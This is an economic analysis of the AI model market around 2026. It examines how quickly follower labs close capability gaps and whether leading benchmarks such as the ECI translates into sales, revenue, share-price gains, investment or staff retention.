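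Some of a model's improvement now comes after its first release, as companies train it further or give it more time to work on each answer. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that this is why the gap is shrinking. A follower with a reasonably good model can improve it in the same ways without building a new one from scratch.

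Catching up also gets easier with time, because reaching a given level of capability takes less and less compute. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7 on the ECI, practically the same as GPT-5 had scored 8.5 months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, about seven times as many.

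Sytsma started from the estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months. At that rate, waiting 8.5 months cuts the training cost by a factor of about 2.7. That leaves a factor of about 2.5 for copying, distillation and errors in the estimates, which roughly fits Epoch's guess about distillation. The savings continue after a model is no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

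### Computing power as a brake

Followers need this help because they have much less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, how large a model it can train, and how many customers it can serve.

If efficiency doubles every six months, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about 20 months. The actual lags are less than half as long, so followers must be making up much of the difference in other ways, such as copying and distillation. They may also put a larger share of their computing power into a single model. If leaders stopped the copying, the lag might grow a great deal, even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

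Epoch expects the gap between the United States and China to narrow little over the next two or three years. American companies are building enormous data centres, while American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief executive, has said that the gap may be "actually widening". The longer-run outcome is less certain, since Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad or smuggle chips, and China may learn to make better ones itself.

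### Whether the lag is shrinking or growing

Cloutier and colleagues make the most direct case that followers are catching up faster. For each era they define, they measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model on that era's benchmarks. In the reasoning era, an updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

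Three eras are very few to draw a trend from, and the result depends on where one sets the start of each. A follower that matches the first model of an era may also still trail the current leader. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their benchmarks.

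A forecast from June 2026 shows how unreliable such trends can be. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to zero on that date. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On December 3, Raschka found that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on the Progress Index, with a score of 337 compared with 368 for Fable 5.2.

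The 93-day figure also depends on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, which had come out on September 1, so it was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3, another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops only when a follower releases something better. Moonshot's lag at release had fallen from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1. Earlier open-weight releases ranged from 71 days behind, for Llama 3.1 405B, to 130 for R1, with no clear trend.

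There is also a reasonable case that the gap is growing. The frontier rose 11.5 points on the ECI in five months, from about 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November. That is roughly twice the usual pace, though the two scores come from different versions of the scale. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Z.ai's models had been gaining 16.2 points a year up to July and Moonshot's 13.8, compared with 25 for Anthropic's, counting Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected customers. If the Chinese companies kept gaining at those rates and the frontier kept its June-to-November pace, the gap would grow by about a point a month.

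However, if followers speed up too a few months later, only the gap in points will have grown. Five months is too short to tell these possibilities apart.

Some reports of a shrinking lead compare different capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites Amodei's May estimate that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and notes that ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But none of the 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, tested cyber capabilities, and open-weight models were still six to seven months behind on those in October (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

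### What would settle the question

The best evidence would come from choosing a level that a leader has just reached and recording when a follower first matches it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* makes a forecast that can be checked this way. It estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored 161 on the ECI in April 2026 and that Chinese models will reach that score around March 2027, 11 months later. Moonshot's trend would reach it sooner, in late December 2026.

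By November 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview, on the Progress Index. That was less than five months after Fable 5's release and about seven months after Mythos Preview's. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored above 161 on the ECI, Chinese companies would have beaten the forecast. If it scored well below 161, the fast catch-up on the Progress Index would probably reflect the choice of tests.

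Measuring how long leads last would require private tests that stay the same from year to year, and testers would need to run open-weight models properly. A fixed rule for what counts as catching up matters just as much, because Epoch's estimate of the lag for early 2026 rises from four months to six when the rule changes.

It would also help to know when companies finish training their models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate that the delay between Mythos and Fable 5 was at most about 114 days. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a follower finishes an equally good one in July and releases it immediately. The releases are two months apart, but the follower finished six months later. So if leaders start to hold their models back for longer, the lag between releases could shrink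 while the lag between finishing dates stays the same or grows.

Models that companies keep private could also show how much distillation matters, because followers can't collect answers from a model they can't use. If followers took much longer to match private models than public ones, measured from when each model finished training, that would suggest they depend heavily on the leaders' answers. If they took about the same time for both, the other ways of catching up would matter more, and keeping a model private would do little to protect a lead.

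## Whether first place brings users and revenue

A model that holds first place for only about seven weeks can still earn its developer a lot of money if customers adopt it quickly and stay after it loses the lead. Spending data show that customers move to better models, but that the company in first place often doesn't earn the most.

### What a small lead is worth

Much of the best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to almost every company's models and can switch between them by changing one line of code. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructs OpenRouter's weekly sales, mostly from archived copies of its web pages. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers over 138 weeks, from February 2024 to October 2026.

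Zhang and colleagues took prices and test results from Artificial Analysis and put the models on a capability scale, much as Epoch AI does for the ECI. One unit is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models differ. The frontier rose by 1.03 units a year, so a unit is roughly 14 ECI points.

They then estimated how capability and price affect sales. For two versions that are alike in other ways, their main estimate implies

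sales of A / sales of B = 15.5^(capability of A − capability of B) × (price of B / price of A)^0.69

Sales here means the number of tokens customers buy. At the same price, a version that is one unit ahead sells about 15 times as much. But one unit is about a year of progress at the frontier, and leads at the top are much smaller. A lead of 0.1 units, or about 1.4 ECI points, means 32% more sales. The 0.77 points by which Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's September scores would mean about 16% more.

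Even that takes time, because customers have to test a new model and adapt their software to it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers make about 12% of the remaining adjustment each week.

| How long a lead of 0.1 units lasts | Extra sales by the end |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 3% |
| 7 weeks | 18% |
| Long enough for all buyers to adjust | 32% |

Some buyers adopt new models faster than this. Zhang and colleagues also tracked 277 applications that buy models through OpenRouter. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within about a week, and its share of the application's use peaked after about four weeks.

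This doesn't mean that the best model sells the most. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of capability by comparing versions from the same developer, so that brand loyalty wouldn't distort the result. They found that a better Claude outsells a worse Claude, but they didn't test whether a slightly better GPT outsells a Claude.

First place often didn't bring the most revenue. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter, although OpenAI's o1 was first on the ECI. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks up to May 2026, while OpenAI led the ECI 93% of the time between September 2024 and June 2026.

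### How far to trust the formula

OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models. The data don't cover large companies with negotiated contracts or the AI companies' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to change models more slowly.

The study's estimate of how capability affects sales hardly changes when each developer's popularity is allowed to vary from quarter to quarter, and it stays within 11% of the main estimate when the ECI replaces the study's own scale. But the effect has weakened over time. A one-unit lead multiplied sales by about 24 before May 2025 and by about 13 afterwards, when customers concentrated on a few frontier versions that differed little in capability.

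The price part of the formula is much less certain. Measuring how customers respond to price requires prices that change for reasons unrelated to quality. Zhang and colleagues tried to use DeepSeek's launch of very cheap models in January 2025, but the same calculation gave similar results for every other eight-week period, so it was only measuring the ordinary differences between expensive and cheap models. Their other methods gave estimates of the price exponent ranging up to about 2.

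The difference determines whether a company with the top model would raise its revenue by charging more. With an exponent of 0.69, doubling the price cuts a version's sales by 38% but raises its revenue by 24%, so every developer ought to charge more. With an exponent of 1.87, the value that developers' profit margins imply, doubling the price cuts sales by 73% and revenue by 45%.

### How fast sales fade

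Zhang and colleagues define a frontier version as one that is among the most capable tenth of models on sale when it launches. They measure its decline from four weeks after launch, when most buyers have had a chance to adopt it. The median frontier version loses half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue in the 12 weeks after that point, three quarters in 20 weeks, and about 96% in a year.

Suppose two new versions are alike except that one has a lead of 0.1 units. Four weeks after launch, the weaker version has 2% of the market and the stronger has 2.6%. If both lose share at the usual rate, seven weeks later the weaker version has 1.3% and the stronger has 1.7%, which is less than the weaker one had at week four.

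The same demand formula predicts this decline. A version's capability is fixed, so its position worsens as rivals improve:

fraction of share kept after a year = 15.5^(−rivals' progress × (1 − own share))

Frontier versions average about 1.6% of the market in their first year. When rivals improve by 1.03 units, the formula predicts that a version will keep about 6% of its share, close to the 4% that Zhang and colleagues measured. It predicts that a developer with 27% of the market will keep 13% of its share, so a leading company that stopped releasing models would lose most of its position within a year.

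Zhang and colleagues also worked out who takes the lost share. They assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old whose price had not changed were as attractive to buyers as they had been the week before. If these versions' combined share fell, the alternatives must have become more attractive, and the researchers could see which ones gained. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the share that frontier versions lost, and price cuts accounted for almost none of the loss.

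The four-fifths figure depends on that assumption. Using versions anywhere from 12 to 45 weeks old gives 76% to 90%, but using versions at least a year old gives 53%. The developer's own newer versions took 10% to 14%, or about a third if customers tend to stay with one company when they upgrade.

A model can lose market share without losing revenue if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale a year later earned only 8% less than it had at the start. The largest AI companies have grown more slowly, and if OpenRouter had grown only as fast as they did, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

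How fast a version loses share also depends on what customers use it for. In programming, which makes up half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, a frontier version's share halves in nine weeks. In role-play, halving takes about seven months, and in translation the share didn't decline. Evidently, either a slightly better model matters less to translation customers, or fewer of them look for one.

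### What stays with the developer

A developer's advantage fades much more slowly than a single version's. Zhang and colleagues found 47 cases in which a new release substantially improved a company's position relative to the five leading developers. The gain averaged 0.51 units in the month of the release, 0.33 six months later and 0.20 after a year. They estimate that such a gain halves in roughly 12 to 17 months, though the data are also consistent with much faster or slower rates. The developer's extra revenue showed no measurable decline within a year, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

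It makes sense for companies to keep building versions that fade so quickly if they carry data, methods and partly trained models from one version to the next. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a 60% profit margin, a version's annualized revenue must reach 2.6 to 3.1 times its training cost within a month of launch to repay that cost. A version that cost $500 million to train would need about $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year. Each version can earn less if several share the cost of the same groundwork.

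A wide lead could also be very valuable if it lasted. If three equal developers each had 27% of sales, one that moved 0.3 units ahead would eventually have 46%, and one that fell 0.3 units behind would have 14%. A lead of 0.3 units is about four ECI points, slightly smaller than Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra for a week in November.

### Customers who buy from several companies

A new leader doesn't necessarily take customers from the old one, because many customers use both. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied three model releases on OpenRouter between January and April 2025 and found that popular applications typically used a mix of models. In the coding applications Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second and several other models had substantial use.

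Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good test of what first place brings. It took the ECI lead in late March 2025, and OpenRouter offered an experimental version for free. Its use jumped immediately but stayed below that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's models and Google's own cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash. Limits on how many requests each customer could send probably kept usage down.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well even though it cost more and ranked lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for the paid version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Aider polyglot coding test, it scored 60.4% without its extended reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that benchmarks don't measure, a strong brand, or better integration with coding tools.

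Fradkin also found that the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly drew usage away from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious effect on rivals. The two Gemini launches didn't visibly take customers from anyone and seem to have expanded the market. These results seem hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that rivals gain four fifths of the share a version loses.

The findings probably differ partly because Fradkin tracked each launch for weeks, while Zhang and colleagues followed versions for a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also unusual, as Zhang and colleagues found that it lost three quarters of its share within four weeks of its successor's release, much faster than the typical version.

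### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI among businesses

Ramp, an American company that handles business spending, publishes the percentage of its customers that pay each AI developer. The earliest figures in this table, for October 2025, come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. The latest come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026).

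| Month | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | First on the ECI at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | OpenAI and Anthropic, tied |

Anthropic went from 21.5 points behind OpenAI to 2.1 points ahead in the six months to April, while OpenAI held first place on the ECI for all but 23 days. Anthropic took the ECI lead only in June. Its 2.1-point lead over OpenAI in April grew slowly, to 3.8 points in July and 4.2 in October.

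Many businesses paid both companies instead of replacing one with the other. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that about 79% of Anthropic's customers in January also paid OpenAI, and that each company lost only about 4% of its business customers a month. At that rate, a company would still have half of its customers after 17 months, whereas a frontier version on OpenRouter loses half of its share in 12 weeks.

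New customers' spending, however, shifted toward Anthropic. According to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), OpenAI received 60% of first-time buyers' spending in early December, and Anthropic received the rest. By mid-March, Anthropic's share was over 73%. OpenAI had regained the ECI lead from Google on December 11 and held it through mid-March.

Ramp's index counts a firm that buys one subscription the same as a firm that spends millions, so it measures how many customers an AI company has, not how much they spend. It does record actual payments, which is an advantage over surveys. Some surveys also come from interested parties. For example, Menlo Ventures, which publishes widely quoted estimates of AI companies' shares of business spending, is a major investor in Anthropic.

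If any ranking predicted Anthropic's rise, it was probably one for coding. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that coding accounts for over 70% of the two companies' revenue. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, both entries tied for first on SWE-bench Verified used it. But that test couldn't distinguish between the top 13 entries, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had outsold Gemini 2.5 Pro despite scoring lower on another coding test, Aider polyglot. Coding tests therefore gave some reason to bet on Anthropic, but not a reliable one.

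Sales on OpenRouter were a better sign. Developers there could switch models easily, and for most of the previous two years they had spent more on Anthropic's models than on any other company's. That is only one case, and OpenRouter's customers might not be ahead of other businesses next time.

Quality problems didn't stop Anthropic's rise either. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Claude's users were complaining of outages, usage limits and worse results when Anthropic took the lead. The report also warned that the lead might not last, because switching to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, cost very little.

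SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, was the fastest-growing developer in October 2026. The share of Ramp's customers paying it rose by 2.2 percentage points in a month, to 6.3%, although none of its models had led the ECI in the previous two years. Kharazian credits its coding tool and a popular agent for this growth, and similar products drove Anthropic's growth.

### Why few businesses bought the top model

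Fable 5 was first on the ECI when it went on general sale, but it sold modestly. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that over about a month it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on its models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was slightly behind Fable 5 on the ECI, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending on its models. In July, businesses spent about 75% as much on Fable 5 as on Sol. Ramp's sample includes more technology firms than usual, so Fable 5 was probably even less popular among businesses generally.

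Anthropic's older models also outsold Fable 5. In July, businesses spent 3.5 times as much on Claude Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, according to Ramp figures relayed by Willison (2026).

Price could explain the whole gap with Sol. Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token, so earning 75% of Sol's revenue means it sold only about three eighths as many tokens. If the two models were equally good, the OpenRouter formula would give that result with a price exponent of about 1.4, well within the range that Zhang and colleagues found. If Fable 5 had a lead of 0.1 units, the exponent would have to be about 1.8, which is still plausible. This is only a rough check, because Ramp's customers differ from OpenRouter's.

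Fable 5 also had an unusually bad start. 赵's *AI商业模式遭冲击？*, a Chinese article summarising Financial Times reporting, says that the US government did not let Anthropic resume sales until July 1, and that data-retention rules slowed uptake. But two months after the launch, Fable 5 had only about 11% of business spending on Anthropic's models, its growth had almost stopped, and Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 had already overtaken it.

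Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index by one point at the time but did not lead the ECI, so its sales could suggest either that first place brings sales or that it doesn't, depending on the index. Neither index shows whether customers chose Opus 5 for its rank, quality or price.

Businesses pay for models near the top. Kharazian reports that the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) took 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September. About 1% of businesses provide 80% of these companies' revenue. The median firm in that group spends $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

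The argument that AI models are becoming a commodity is partly wrong. Some customers have work demanding enough to make a better model worth a high price, and they provide most of the revenue. But they mostly choose among the leading models rather than always buying the top one.

Even the leading group faces pressure from cheaper models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Frontier models' share of tokens also fell, from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, partly because some companies now make a cheaper model the default for all their staff. Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has invested almost $1 billion in Anthropic, said that most people don't need to work at the frontier.

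### Launches, leads and company revenue

The two companies' total revenue follows a similar pattern. Companies and the press usually quote annualised revenue, which is recent sales projected over a year. Willison cites Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion in July.

If Fable 5's share of Anthropic's total sales matched the share Ramp found, it was bringing in about $7 billion a year by July. That would explain only about 40% of the $18 billion increase, even if none of its customers would otherwise have bought another Claude model. The rest would have come from models that were not in first place.

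OpenAI's recent launches are a better test, because they came close together and held different places on the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Release | Place on the ECI | OpenAI's annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Behind Fable 5 | Rose 35% between the start of July and late August |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | First by October | Rose 13.4% between August 27 and September 24 |
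| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | About level with Fable 5.2 | Roughly flat in October and November |

The GPT-5.6 figure comes from the Financial Times, via Willison, and the GPT-6 figure is an estimate from TickerTrends (2026), *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth*. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion in October and November. The percentages are not exactly comparable because the periods differ in length and TickerTrends puts the November level at $56 billion.

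Still, the largest rise followed a model that was not first. GPT-6 Astra's launch brought a burst of growth, but TickerTrends estimates that revenue then rose just 1.9% between October 2 and November 25, even though Astra held or shared the ECI record for more than half of that time.

Landymore reports that insiders largely blame the flat revenue on GPT-6.2's disappointing debut. That can't be the full explanation, since the model came out more than six weeks after growth stopped. Spending was also growing slowly across the market. Kharazian found that businesses' token spending in October rose 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic.

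GPT-6.2 does seem to have sold badly, though. According to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, it accounted for 5.9% of spending through OpenAI's API, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its launch. Both models were at or near the top of the ECI. An early tester, Matt Shumer, found GPT-6.2 almost unusable for complex tasks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company still had much to do to make its models easier to work with, which a capability score doesn't measure directly.

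虎嗅网 also reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. Anthropic led the ECI for most of July and August, and OpenAI led for most of September, so first place can't explain a gap that large. Their customers also differ. SemiAnalysis estimates that businesses provide over 90% of Anthropic's revenue but about 60% of OpenAI's.

### Why rankings matter less to consumers

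People who use a chatbot at home usually choose an app, and the company chooses which model answers them. Zhang and colleagues expect a version's traffic in these apps to fall at least as fast as on OpenRouter, because developers usually switch the default model when they release a new one. Customers stay with the app when its model changes, so a ranking of models matters to the company mainly if it persuades people to try a different app.

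On December 2, just over three weeks after Anthropic set a new ECI record, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to 虎嗅网. Many of these people started using ChatGPT when it had few competitors, and their past conversations and habits are there. A rival's two-point lead on an unfamiliar benchmark gives them little reason to switch.

More users don't always mean more profit. Axios reported in March that OpenAI was losing money on consumers because it subsidised their use. It has since begun to sell advertising, and 虎嗅网 puts its annualised advertising revenue at $3 billion, about 6% of its total revenue. Advertising income depends on how many people use ChatGPT and how often, so OpenAI can earn more from a large, loyal audience even when another company has the top model.

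Google also has the advantage of being able to put its Gemini models into products people already use, such as its search engine. Zhang and colleagues note that the number of tokens Google processes across all its products has grown at least as fast as the number on OpenRouter. Google held the ECI lead for only 45 days between September 2024 and June 2026. Google's token count includes AI features that people never chose, so it measures Google's reach better than it measures how much people like Gemini.

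### Separating first place from quality

Neither Fradkin nor Zhang and colleagues separate the effect of ranking first from the effect of being more capable. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, sales rise smoothly with capability, and a model gets no extra sales for passing the one above it. If first place brings customers through news coverage, or because managers tell their staff to use "the best model", the formula would not capture this effect.

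In a side analysis, they compared how much share existing versions lost over the eight weeks after a rival of similar or greater capability came out. The loss was about the same whether the rival was slightly worse or slightly better. This is what we would expect if passing the leader brought no special reward, but three comparable rivals typically came out in each eight-week period, so the effect of any one is hard to see.

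Near-ties could provide a better test. Researchers could collect every model that scored within one point of the ECI record on the day of its release. Some of these models took first place and others just missed it, largely by luck, so the two groups should be about equally capable. For example, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, 0.3 points apart. The researchers would predict each model's sales from its capability, price and developer, then check whether the models that took first place sold more than predicted. They would need to use the scores published at the time, because customers couldn't have responded to later corrections.

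But there aren't many such models. Suppose a model's actual sales typically differ from the prediction by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. With 17 models on each side, about as many as have led the ECI since GPT-4, the study could reliably detect an effect only if first place multiplied sales by about 2.6. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 470 models on each side. Researchers could add near-ties from Arena's many boards and the Artificial Analysis index, but they would often be counting the same models again.

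Revisions to the rankings offer another test, because they can change a model's place while the model stays the same. When Artificial Analysis replaced an old version of its index, Fable 5.1's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra became a tie. If Fable 5.1's sales fell more than those of similar models in the following weeks, the lost lead would be a likely cause. Researchers could repeat this comparison for every revision that changed the order at the top, and check whether sales respond more when the press reports the change.

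## Whether first place brings investment, staff and computing power

Even if most customers don't care which model is first, investors and researchers might. A company that took the top spot could then raise money more cheaply, hire better people and buy more chips, which could turn a short lead into a long one.

### How share prices react to new models

The best-known market reaction to an AI model followed the release of DeepSeek's R1, which was not in first place. When R1 came out on January 20, 2025, OpenAI's o1 led the ECI. A week later Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 17% of its value in a day. Taboga (2026) compares this episode with the days around the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which entered the Artificial Analysis index in third place, in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

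| | After R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Around Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

Taboga thinks investors reacted to R1's cost. Customers paid $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 and $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek reported very low training costs. If a model that good needed so little computing power, companies might buy fewer chips. R1's test scores were public from the first day, but shares moved only after people had used the model and analysed its costs. The fear of lower chip sales has so far proved wrong, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

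Kimi K3 wasn't especially cheap, and the largest losses fell on two other Chinese developers. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model, so Zhipu lost a kind of top spot, and its value fell by a third in two trading days. But MiniMax held no such position and also fell 17%, while Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish strong open-weight models, fell by about 1%. Taboga attributes the difference to Alibaba and Tencent having other businesses through which to earn money from AI, whereas Zhipu and MiniMax mostly sell models. Earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and an escalation of the war between the United States and Iran came on the same days, so Taboga does not treat any of the figures as the effect of a release.

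Studies of many releases average out some of this noise. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures firms' exposure to AI by how much their shares tend to rise when people use more AI. In the five trading days after 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the most exposed fifth of firms gained 1.7% more than the least exposed fifth, or 0.9% more after standard adjustments for risk. The response to 36 releases by other developers was weaker. So investors pay more attention to some developers than to others, but the first five include DeepSeek and Meta, which have not led the ECI in the past two years. The firms in the study are also mostly users and suppliers of AI, not the developers.

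Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, tests the effect of rank more directly, though with government bonds. Across 47 releases, long-term American bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of a typical closed model and rose by about as much around that of a typical open-weight one. The size of the reaction did not vary meaningfully with the model's Arena score or its distance from the frontier. The sample is small, and because bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, these results are little evidence of whether a company profits from being first.

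### Alphabet and Gemini 3

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is the clearest case of a company's shares rising after its model took first place. Gemini 3 Pro took the ECI lead on November 18, 2025. Six days later, Alphabet's shares rose more than 5% to a record, adding roughly $180 billion to its value. Reuters' *Alphabet races toward $4 trillion valuation as AI-fueled gains accelerate* (2025) lists strong early reviews of Gemini 3 as one reason, alongside Google's cloud growth, a court's decision not to break up the company, and Berkshire Hathaway's purchase of shares.

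Another reason Alphabet's shares soared that week was news of talks between Meta and Google over the use of Google's chips (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also reported that Alphabet had gained nearly $1 trillion in market value since mid-October, a month before Gemini 3 came out. The best sign that investors cared about the model itself was that shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest backers, fell to a two-month low on worries about competition from Gemini.

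Alphabet suffered no visible harm from losing first place. OpenAI retook the ECI lead on December 11. In January, Alphabet's value reached $4 trillion when Apple agreed to build its next AI models on Gemini, according to Marianas Variety's *Alphabet hits $4 trillion valuation as AI refocus lifts sentiment*. Gemini's quality may have influenced Apple's choice, but Apple evidently didn't require Gemini to be first that month.

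Alphabet's share price alone can't show whether taking first place attracts investment, because Google has taken the ECI lead only twice since September 2024. If the shares typically move 1.8% on an ordinary day, researchers would need about 25 days on which Google took the lead to reliably detect a 1% gain.

### What private investors pay for

Private investors have put large sums into companies that have never led the ECI. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast from around January, ranked xAI's models fourth among those of five companies and noted that xAI had just raised $20 billion. In the days after Kimi K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock market listing at about $30 billion. At about 100 times the company's annual recurring revenue, investors would be paying almost entirely for expected growth.

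David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, started Ineffable Intelligence in 2026, and investors soon valued it at $5.1 billion. Silver's reputation is a likely reason, since they can't have been paying for a place on a leaderboard. If his reputation was the reason, the staff attracted the investment.

Many investors also avoid betting on one winner. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios (*AI's endless game of thrones*) that a single dominant company would be the bigger worry. Taboga notes that Amazon has invested in both companies and that Alphabet, which owns Google, has invested in Anthropic, so Alphabet gains when Anthropic does well. Such cross-ownership weakens the link between rank and money, because part of the leader's gain goes to a competitor.

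To tell whether investors were responding to a company's rank or to how promising it otherwise looked, one would need the date they agreed the price of each funding round, which can be well before the announcement, and the company's rank on that date. The useful comparison would be between companies with similar revenue and growth, only some of which had recently taken first place.

### Where researchers go

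Better figures exist for staff. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports how many people each company hired for every one who left. In 2025, the investment firm SignalFire measured retention as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later (TechRepublic, *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*). SignalFire's 2026 edition has no retention figures for individual AI companies.

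| Developer | Days first on the ECI, September 2024 to June 2026 | Hires per departure | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 590 | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 45 | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |
| Anthropic | 0 | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| Meta | 0 | 3 (2025) | 64% |

Anthropic did best on both measures, though it never held first place during those 21 months. In the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was far ahead of anything Google had, Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left. That ratio fell to 2 over a period in which Google's models took first place twice.

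These ratios partly measure growth, since a company that doubles in size every year must hire many more people than it loses. Growth can be taken out with a little arithmetic:

share of staff who leave each year = growth rate / (hires per departure − 1)

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by an average of 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. That implies that about 7% of Anthropic's staff and about 21% of OpenAI's leave each year. These numbers are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years. SignalFire's figures work out at about 11% a year for Anthropic and 18% for OpenAI. By both estimates, OpenAI lost people faster, although it held first place for most of the period.

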